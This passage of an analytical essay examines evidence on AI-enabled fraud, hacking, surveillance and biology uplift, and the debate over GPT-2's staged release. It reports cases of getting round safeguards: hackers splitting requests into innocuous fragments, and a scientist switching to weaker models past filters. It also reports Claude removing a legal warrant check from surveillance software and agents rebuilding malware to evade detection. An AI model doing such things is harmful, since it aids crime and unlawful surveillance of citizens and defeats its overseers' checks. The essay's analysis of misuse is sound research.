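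These shares are a poor measure of how often fraudsters use AI. According to PPC Land, analysts applied the label only when the person complaining had mentioned AI. Someone fooled by a convincing chatbot would have no reason to mention it, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Some complaints may also be counted wrongly as AI fraud, because the victim mistook a fluent stranger for a machine or put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people.

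The label also combines different technologies, including voice cloning, which may not involve a language model. The FBI's examples include written chat, cloned voices of relatives in distress, fake videos of celebrities endorsing investments and faked voices in job interviews.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, mostly because a larger share of them concerned investment scams, where losses are high with or without AI. In investment scams, the average loss was $145,000 when the victim mentioned AI and $118,000 overall. In romance scams, it was about $30,000 when the victim mentioned AI and about $40,000 overall. Since victims decide whether to mention AI, both differences are weak evidence of how AI affects losses.

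Some larger estimates come from multiplying the same figures. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion and that of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, both about seven times the FBI's figures. Fraud is certainly underreported, but multiplying the AI figure by seven doesn't fix any of the problems with the label. Even a perfect count of fraud involving AI wouldn't show how much fraud AI caused, because some of the victims would have lost their money to a human scammer anyway.

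### The British figures

In Britain, the trade body UK Finance collects fraud figures from banks and card companies instead of complaints from the public. It counts cases by defrauded card or account, not by person (UK Finance, 2026). Total losses in 2025 were £1.28 billion, up 4%, according to Financial Planning Today.

Authorised push payment fraud, in which the fraudster tricks victims into making a bank transfer themselves, is the type of fraud that depends most on persuasion. Payment Expert (2026) reports that losses from it rose 19% to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, fell 5%. Within push payment fraud, losses to investment scams rose 40% and those to romance scams rose 23%.

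This is roughly the pattern that more persuasive fraudsters would produce. But chatbots were already widespread in 2024, when the number of push payment cases fell by 20%. UK Finance credited better detection and greater public awareness, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. An explanation based on language models would have to account for both years. Losses in 2025 were 9% above that article's total for 2024, not 4%, so UK Finance has presumably revised the 2024 figure.

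In FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, UK Finance's head of economic crime, Ruth Ray, says AI makes investment fraud easier because criminals can polish their messages and quickly put up websites that look legitimate. The City of London Police also say the reports they receive show growing use of AI. Neither gives a figure for how much fraud AI has added. Open Banking (2026) monitors payments made directly between bank accounts. The banks it quotes say fraud is becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different, and is growing about as fast as the payments.

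### What limits fraud now

Even when a chatbot does the talking, other parts of the business limit how much a fraudster can steal, including the need to find victims. The fake dating agency had a chatbot to flirt with people but still had to buy advertisements, and OpenAI thinks their careful targeting was a key reason people responded. In Britain, 66% of push payment cases start online and another 17% start by phone or text, so much depends on what technology and telecoms companies let through. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher legal duties on the largest platforms, though UK Finance represents banks, which have an interest in this because they often have to reimburse victims.

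Fraudsters also have to get past the platforms' checks. The Chinese studio wrote code that showed a different interface while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and varied the code in each app so the companies would not link them. It got access to Claude through resellers and throwaway accounts. Models can help with some of this because they can write software, but a platform that catches one app or account may be able to find the rest. OpenAI's investigation in Poipet began with a tip from WhatsApp.

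Modest changes in bank security can also hide or mimic the effect of a better chatbot on fraud losses. British financial firms stopped about 70p of every £1 that fraudsters tried to steal in 2025, so fraudsters took about 30p. If banks stopped 85p, fraudsters would have to double their attempts to take the same amount. If banks stopped only 60p, losses would rise by a third without any change in the scams.

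The fraudster then has to move the money to where nobody can take it back. Herley counted an attack as a failure if the thief had the victim's password but couldn't make an irreversible transfer, and he noted that thieves had to recruit and manage "mules", people who pass on stolen money, to empty bank accounts. Some criminals now send couriers to collect gold from victims' homes. The FBI received about 725 complaints about this in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or around $430,000 each. Americans also reported sending $389 million through cryptocurrency machines that take cash, 58% more than the year before.

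Cryptocurrency loosens this last constraint more than a language model does, because a victim who has moved savings out of the bank can then send them to a stranger without the bank seeing the second payment. A fraudster can also combine the two, using a model to persuade someone over several weeks to trust an investment, and cryptocurrency to keep the money.

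## Can unskilled people now do what once took specialists?

Language models now let some people do specialist work they couldn't otherwise do, most clearly in a language they don't speak. The evidence on hacking is less clear, because most of the hackers AI companies have described already had some skill. In laboratory biology, the main controlled trial found that novices with language models did about as well as novices with only the internet.

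A model can speed up a task its user already knows how to do, or do one the user could not do at all. An Arabic translator who works for a spy ring might use one to finish a day's work in an hour, which would make the ring more productive. Someone who speaks no Arabic could use the same model to hold a conversation that would once have required hiring a translator, which could let new people take up spying.

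### What OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes three groups of hackers who fitted ChatGPT into methods they already used, and concludes that it gave them no new offensive capability. A Russian-speaking malware developer asked many questions that required deep knowledge of Windows. A Chinese-speaking group, which OpenAI judged technically competent but unsophisticated, wanted phishing emails in several languages and help with debugging. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers asked for innocuous-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

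Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In its view, AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored and individual hackers.

Part of the disagreement comes from the dates, since OpenAI's conclusion could have been right for 2025 and no longer hold for 2026. The Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT as an adviser and had to run the code himself. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report, Claude carried out or coordinated much of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. Anthropic first documented a suspected state-sponsored group working this way in November 2025, a month after OpenAI's report. By September 2026, it had found the same approach among every class of hacker it investigated.

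The two companies also used different baselines. OpenAI asked whether the hackers had gained anything they could not have got from "publicly available resources". That measures what information exists, which can differ greatly from what a particular person can do with it. Anyone can buy a surgery textbook, but few readers could then remove an appendix. By OpenAI's test, a model that performed the operation for them would have added nothing new. Anthropic instead compared each campaign with the staff it would have needed a year earlier, so one person doing the work of ten counts as a large change even if every step is familiar.

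The two companies largely agree about technique. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique, but that their economics had changed. Finding targets, breaking in, building tools and sorting stolen data used to take skilled staff. Models now do much of this work quickly and on many targets at once.

That statement needs qualifying, because two of the operations involved software flaws that nobody had publicly documented. One group used automated research to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Finding unknown flaws is an old way of breaking into computers, which is presumably why Anthropic doesn't count it as a novel technique. But the distinction may matter little to a defender who has no fix for the flaw.

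OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn its 2025 conclusion, but it now describes the threat in terms much closer to Anthropic's. In February, its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) still emphasised that malicious users combine AI with traditional tools. The accompanying report dealt mainly with scams and influence operations, so it added little evidence about hacking. In August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said people should prepare for routine AI-related attacks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026).

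In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described AI as changing the "speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity". It said there is now a limited opportunity to strengthen defences before advanced hacking capabilities become widely available. Both companies have also signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. These policy statements do not re-examine the hackers from 2025 or test whether an unskilled person can now do what they did.

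### Replacing a translator

Anthropic's clearest case of a replaced skill involves an operator who worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic but wanted to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian Army. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator during conversations that lasted several days. The operator offered some targets money for information. Anthropic believes the work served the Chinese government and thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for state security.

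Scammers in Cambodia had used ChatGPT to sound like American lawyers, but recruiting was harder. A recruiter has to notice hesitation, answer unexpected questions and avoid small mistakes that would make a soldier's acquaintance suspicious.

The operator also had no way to judge the Arabic, so he or she told Claude to play an Arabic-speaking expert and review the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. A model may miss its own mistakes when it reviews its work. The case shows that someone without Arabic could run such an operation, but not that the messages fooled native speakers, because Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to become an informant. Claude also refused several requests, including one for help with a covert interrogation.

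How much the model added depends on whose abilities are considered. The operator could now hold a conversation in a language he or she could not read. China's security services can hire Arabic speakers, so for them the main gain was probably lower cost and greater speed. They may also be able to run more such operations if interpreters with security clearance are scarce.

### Replacing a team of engineers

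In Mali, one person used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance platform. Anthropic thinks the person was an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, working with the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the software that writes the dossiers, at the person's request.

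Claude seems to have replaced labour here more than knowledge. Anthropic doesn't describe the consultant's training, but an intelligence service is unlikely to give such a project to someone who knows nothing about software. The service also supplied access to the phone networks, which no model could have provided. Without Claude, the government might have hired a larger team or bought a system abroad, since companies already sell surveillance software to states. Anthropic's report includes an account apparently linked to one such vendor, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, whose brochure journalists had found among leaked Colombian military files.

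Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's part in the design work but not the surveillance, because the finished platform runs on local computers with a local model. A person who uses a model to write software keeps the software, even if the model's developer later cuts off access.

Chinese officials have similarly substituted AI for analysts. According to Anthropic, an intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit could already do this work, but it can now do more of it. This still matters considerably to the people it investigates, because an office with fewer limits on its time can open files on private citizens as well as cardinals.

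A case from Yemen shows the limits of software alone. A group there used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket, assigning separate copies of the model to write code, do research and check the code. The group already had the hardware and some expertise with it. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

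### Replacing hackers

Anthropic's claim about unsophisticated attackers is harder to support from its own cases, because several of the attackers had relevant experience.

| Operator | Signs of earlier skill | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking political activist | Little known | Got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | The collective was known for large data thefts | Took data belonging to about 200 organisations by breaching one software supplier |
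| Russian-speaking extortionist | Had broken into hotel-booking and finance companies | Attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | Two were computing students, one with an internship at a security company | Targeted about 50 organisations and got into at least three |
| Russian espionage operator | Public reporting links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group | Took emails from at least eight organisations |

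Anthropic cites the espionage operator's campaign as one of three that until recently would have needed many skilled people. It may be a good example of saved labour, but it is hardly evidence that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated, because the operator is a hacker with links to a Russian state group.

The activist is a better example. Working alone in the spring of 2026, the activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management service. The activist combined these records with data from older breaches in a search engine holding tens of millions of entries, then published it so that anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement by name. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can raise a low-level activist to the standard of the most capable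 hacking groups. But it says almost nothing about what this person could do before using Claude, so any estimate of the improvement is a guess.

The ShinyHunters affiliates often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the details, and Anthropic thinks that in many cases they did not understand the systems they were stealing from. One of them went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The affiliates were experienced criminals, but the model seems to have spared them from having to learn each victim's systems, which usually takes a human intruder a long time.

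These cases don't show how often a beginner would succeed, since Anthropic reports only the most notable misuse. The hackers also didn't use Anthropic's Mythos models, whose release the company had restricted, so their results don't show what a beginner could do with the strongest model available.

If the techniques are familiar, existing defences should still work, and experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) argue that established security measures can largely control the danger. This is persuasive for measures that close off a route entirely, such as fixing a known flaw before anyone exploits it, but less so for measures that work by wasting an attacker's time. The Russian espionage operator had AI agents check whether security products had detected the operation's malicious software, and rebuild it if they had. Responding to each detection once took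 skilled labour, but may now take only some computing time.

### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers can't ethically ask beginners to steal from companies, but they have tested whether language models help beginners with biology. The largest trial in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In it, 153 people with minimal experience had eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, to attempt five tasks that together imitate the process of producing a virus from genetic material. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

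Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the group with models did better on 16 of 17 measures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people produced all 17 results, and someone who did well at one stage was probably more likely to do well at the next.

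Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice contributed to the result, which many people had taken as proof that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from text. In one task, participants first chose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed. But the participants' notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials and method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied.

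The 41% figure may overstate beginners' practical skills, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful workers. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the others, so a repeat of the trial might show a larger benefit.

Results are very different for biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with novices using them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

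There are more examples of models replacing skill in hacking than in biology, perhaps because hacking takes place almost entirely on computers. An agent can do the work directly, see quickly whether a step has failed and try something else. In a laboratory, the model has to rely on a beginner to carry out the steps and describe what went wrong.

The most recent trial was much smaller and tested only written plans. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either its own model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Assessors looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

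That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The sample was small and included one extreme result, which makes a real difference hard to detect. Because both groups had a model, the comparison can at best show what Beam adds to Kimi K3, not what either adds to web search.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether controlled trials overstate or understate AI's effect on biology in the real world. Threat reports describe some real use, though mostly by trained people. In one of Anthropic's cases, a working scientist, whom the company does not accuse of intending harm, spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the scientist used two of its weakest ones, and the company judged their help "primarily clerical". That description seems to understate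 the help a little, in Anthropic's favor, since the models also suggested and designed studies. Because the user was a trained scientist, the case provides little evidence about what an amateur could do.

### When more of the same becomes something new

An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can make up for a lack of skill by making more attempts. As an invented example, suppose an amateur hacker succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt takes a week. In a year of 50 attempts, he can expect one success. If a model cuts each attempt to an hour without improving his odds, he can make 2,000 attempts in a working year and expect 40 successes. An expert who spends a week on each target and succeeds 80% of the time would also expect 40.

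He still could not break into one particular bank. If he lacks the skill to get past its defences, another hundred attempts will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Repeated attempts will probably also fail in any project with a step that the model can't perform, such as making a rocket fly straight or keeping cells alive in a dish.

In surveillance, scale alone can create a new capability. Any police force can investigate one phone number. A force that can investigate only a few hundred has to decide who deserves suspicion, and most people are safe because nobody has time to investigate them. A system that can write a dossier on any of 25 million numbers removes that protection, even though an analyst could have compiled any one of the dossiers by hand.

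Speed can matter in a similar way. If a company takes a day to notice an intruder and shut him out, cutting a break-in from ten days to five makes little difference, because the company stops him either way. Cutting it to three hours lets him leave with the data before anyone responds.

Finally, someone who no longer needs a team doesn't have to find people willing to help. The Internet Research Agency had to hire hundreds of employees, and some of them talked to journalists. The French-speaking activist had no colleagues who could refuse, demand a share or go to the press.

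## Was OpenAI right to release GPT-2 in stages?

OpenAI's 2019 decision to release GPT-2 in stages was reasonable at the time, but it probably prevented little misuse. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models that hackers and scammers use now, and OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. The company's concerns about misuse were closer to right for the models that followed.

### Nine months in 2019

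OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from about 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a passage, the model could continue it in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. It also sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, which listed four ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. The company therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code.

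The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, or weights, and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released the versions from smallest to largest because larger ones tended to write coherent text more reliably, which would make them more useful to everyone, including propagandists.

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the version with 355 million parameters, and defined it as releasing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to study their properties and effects. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on November 5 (Synced, 2019).

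In May, the company judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model. It also considered how much human help each size needed to produce coherent text, the demand for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It thought many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million version, so withholding that version would have achieved little.

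### What OpenAI and its partners found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, sorted possible attackers by skill and resources. The least capable had few skills and were motivated by ideology or curiosity. The next group were programmers who could build a tool such as a spam bot. The most capable were well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for governments.

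OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, which the researchers attributed to press coverage of the announcement. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people taking part understood little about the technology. The researchers found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. By November they thought the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had believed. But they could not see what the most capable groups were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

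Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first study, they picked the most readable stories from each batch. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. But in one group of readers that OpenAI described in August, the figures were 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the *Times*.

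Their follow-up left out the human selection because a spammer might not bother with it. Each version of GPT-2 generated 300 stories from the same opening sentence, taken from an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and software removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

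| Version | When OpenAI released it | Average credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | November | 6.91 |

The credibility scores of the two largest versions of GPT-2 differed by about 0.06 points on each four-point question that readers answered, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. That version, released in August, had brought the bigger gain in credibility.

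These scores compare the versions only with one another, on a single news event. The researchers also surveyed readers of one version at a time instead of randomly assigning people among all three. Many readers could not follow the stories' logic, and one complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Yet none of them suggested that a machine might be the author. People who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

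Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether GPT-2 could imitate extremists. They trained four copies further, each on writing from one ideology: white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, jihadist Islamism or anarchism. They had each copy complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and the researchers' software could largely group the output by ideology.

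The copies' arguments were less consistent. The white-supremacist copy's output at one point called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because its training text included the terrorist Anders Breivik's manifesto, which sets out such arguments to refute them. The work shows that someone with a collection of extremist writing could produce much more text like it. The researchers had not yet tested whether the text would convince anybody, and extremists could already circulate the originals.

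Solaiman and colleagues also tried to detect GPT-2's writing automatically. People had written half of the samples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple program that looked at words and word pairs was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% for the largest. They built a better detector from another language model, RoBERTa, which was right about 95% of the time for the largest version. Attackers could make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. When the researchers did this with Amazon reviews, one detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

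Even 95% is too low for a website where people write most of the posts. Suppose a machine writes 10,000 of a million posts and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the detector would flag only 990 posts that people wrote. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected platforms to keep relying on other clues, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

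### The arguments at the time

Many academics in language processing disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarized their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. In a tweet that Packt Hub reprinted, the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work.

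OpenAI was easy to accuse of seeking publicity because it gave journalists a demonstration of the full model while outside researchers at first got only the smallest one. Still, a company that wanted the public to become more sceptical of text online had an honest reason to seek publicity. If OpenAI was right that the attention got people on the forums talking about misuse, the publicity also had a downside.

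Hugh Zhang made a fuller case for publishing the model in his Gradient essay "OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model". He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. People are harder to fool once they know that photographs can be faked, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. He pointed out that Stalin had rewritten history with doctored photographs when few people knew that was possible, while society had survived decades of Photoshop fairly well.

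Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too weak to be directly useful to a malicious actor. In OpenAI's best-known sample, about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, the animals were named after their single horn and then described as having four. He added that OpenAI had chosen a prompt so strange that nonsense would fit it. But according to a correction to the essay, Zhang had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

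His argument about deception is a stronger case for publicising GPT-2 than for letting everyone download it. He gave other reasons for a full release, including that researchers need to check and build on each other's results. He also accepted that a short delay might be sensible for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, if the company committed to a release date.

Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that fake media had never been so easy to generate. He called the comparison with Photoshop misleading because photographs usually support a claim made in words. If people could no longer trust the words, they would have to give something up, perhaps anonymity, since websites might have to verify every user.

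Zelikman worried most about fake grassroots support, because GPT-2 could word each comment differently. The fake net neutrality comments of 2017 had come from a template. But nobody exposed that template until the comment period ended, so anyone who wanted to flood a public consultation in 2019 could still have used a template.

Zelikman also argued that researchers should use GPT-2, where the stakes were limited, to work out rules for publication before they had to apply them to a more dangerous model. He expected a copy of the model to appear within months whatever OpenAI did, and he acknowledged that the governments and corporations with the most to gain from it could build their own.

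Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a similar reason in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said people would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI research, and that someone had to create them if none existed.

### Two students and a fake-news generator

In August, soon after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University released a replica of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI didn't release the original until more than two months later. The students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had no experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* values the computing used to train the replica, which Google provided, at about $50,000. The replica predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most of the standard tests they tried.

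Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if GPT-2 was hard to reproduce, and that a great many people could have reproduced it as they did. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text they had generated.

Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, built a copy and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He later admitted in an *Addendum* that he had made "rookie mistakes" in measuring how good his copy was. OpenAI's restraint led at least one person to hold back, but that made little difference once Gokaslan and Cohen had published.

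The two Brown students had built on code from Grover, a model developed in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) to study machine-written propaganda. Grover could write an article from a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" and invent an author for it. Its largest version was the same size as GPT-2 and cost about $25,000 in computing to train.

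Zellers and colleagues paid people to rate, from 1 to 3, whether articles read as if they came from a trustworthy source. Human-written propaganda scored 2.19, and versions rewritten by the language model Grover scored 2.42, although Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than human-written news. The question was mostly about style, so the result doesn't show that Grover's propaganda persuaded more people.

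"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, argued for publishing models that generate fake news because they could help detect it. Grover's largest version recognised its own articles 92% of the time after training on 5,000 examples. The best detectors built from other models managed about 70%, but they had less than a quarter as many parameters. A Grover detector the same size as the best of these scored about 80%, so size accounted for more than half of the apparent advantage.

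OpenAI's results also count against the idea that a text generator is its own best detector. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's output more accurately than a version of GPT-2 of similar size did. Training RoBERTa to do this still required samples of GPT-2's output. In May, OpenAI had published large samples from all four versions, including the ones it was withholding, so other researchers could also build detectors without the full model.

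Samples of GPT-2's output are less useful against an attacker who has trained the model further. To prepare for such an attacker, researchers need a model they can train themselves. The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further and found that the detector Grover became much worse at spotting its writing. The team suggested that a network could merit suspicion if Grover flagged even 1% or 2% of its posts, because Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. This works only if Grover wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of human posts, and the team's test was too small to establish that.

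Zellers and colleagues also limited their release. They put the smaller versions of Grover online and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams, after checking each application. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers called this process far from ideal because it took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules alone. He thought Grover posed little danger at that point because it needed extensive human direction. He also thought a serious adversary would train a bigger model.

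In practice, the two teams disagreed mostly about how many researchers should have the largest model and how soon. Grover's results offer some support for releasing smaller versions first. With no more than a few hundred articles from the largest version, the researchers' detector did no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%.

### GPT-2's own danger

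GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous. A propagandist needs articles that support a particular message, and GPT-2 was hard to steer. OpenAI said GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics. By Musser's formula, using a model with that success rate would save money if checking a draft was more than twice as fast as writing a post, which seems possible for short posts. But a "reasonable" sample could still argue for the wrong side.

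The lack of misuse during 2019 is weaker evidence than OpenAI made it sound. The public had only the smaller versions until late August, and testing those can't rule out that misuse begins only once a model is good enough to be worth the effort. The later record is more informative, because Narayanan and Kapoor still knew of no documented misuse outside research more than three years after the full release.

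OpenAI did not have this evidence in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote noticeably better than earlier models, and OpenAI had no experience of how people would use it and could not take it back once people had downloaded it. A short delay was a sensible response to that uncertainty, even though the danger turned out to be small.

### The forecast about its successors

People have used later models for everything on OpenAI's list of possible misuses, including filling fake news sites, impersonating people and writing phishing emails. OpenAI also correctly predicted that such technology would make disinformation cheaper. It was less clearly right to imply that the public faced serious trouble, since most of the known covert campaigns that used language models have increased their output more than their audience.

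OpenAI also did not say in its February announcement when the danger would arrive. In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared this problem to betting on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still lose money by getting the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Clark saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies. He was especially wary of giving governments powers they would not give back, but Willison notes that he still wanted them to monitor AI more systematically.

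OpenAI later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It explained that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap, so the only way to prepare was to practise on weaker systems. It had since come to expect gradual progress and preferred to learn from how people used each model.

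Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, rejected this account. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, just as the company now recommended. He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that the new account would encourage OpenAI to keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

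The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The announcement is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and the May update lists practical considerations such as demand and replication. Clark talked about practising for artificial general intelligence, but practice is useful whether progress is sudden or gradual. But Brundage was defending his own work, and OpenAI may have been right that its caution was out of proportion to GPT-2's abilities.

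### What the delay achieved

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI staged the release to allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. The delay could protect against misuse for only about six months, until Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy. The final stage of the delay hardly protected anyone. OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

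During those six months, the delay mainly affected people who could not build such a model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues made the same point, and noted that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy because it had already described the method. The attackers they considered most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 were also best able to copy it.

The delay was more useful for research and for setting an example. Kreps and McCain's surveys, the Middlebury tests and OpenAI's detector all came out before or alongside the full model. More people could have done most of this work equally well after an immediate release, but it would have been too late to affect the decision. The developer Hugging Face and the Grover team also adopted similar approaches. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful for a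 model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent.

The staged release had some weaknesses as a precedent. OpenAI chose who could study the full model, and several of those researchers co-wrote its report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose instead, so that outside testers need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A developer also has to keep the larger model secure between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

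The harm from the delay was modest too. Programmers built writing assistants and code-completion tools on the smaller versions, and researchers who needed a full-sized model could apply to OpenAI or the Grover team, or use the students' copy from August. If OpenAI had committed to a date, as Zhang suggested, it might have seemed less interested in publicity. But it would have been under pressure to publish on that date even if its partners had found something alarming.

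## When does restricting a model reduce misuse?

Restricting a model reduces misuse when the people shut out have no alternative that is nearly as good, and it helps most when defenders use the extra time to fix weaknesses. Both conditions were probably met in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations. They usually aren't met for propaganda, because anyone can already download a model that writes it well enough.

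### Ways to restrict a model

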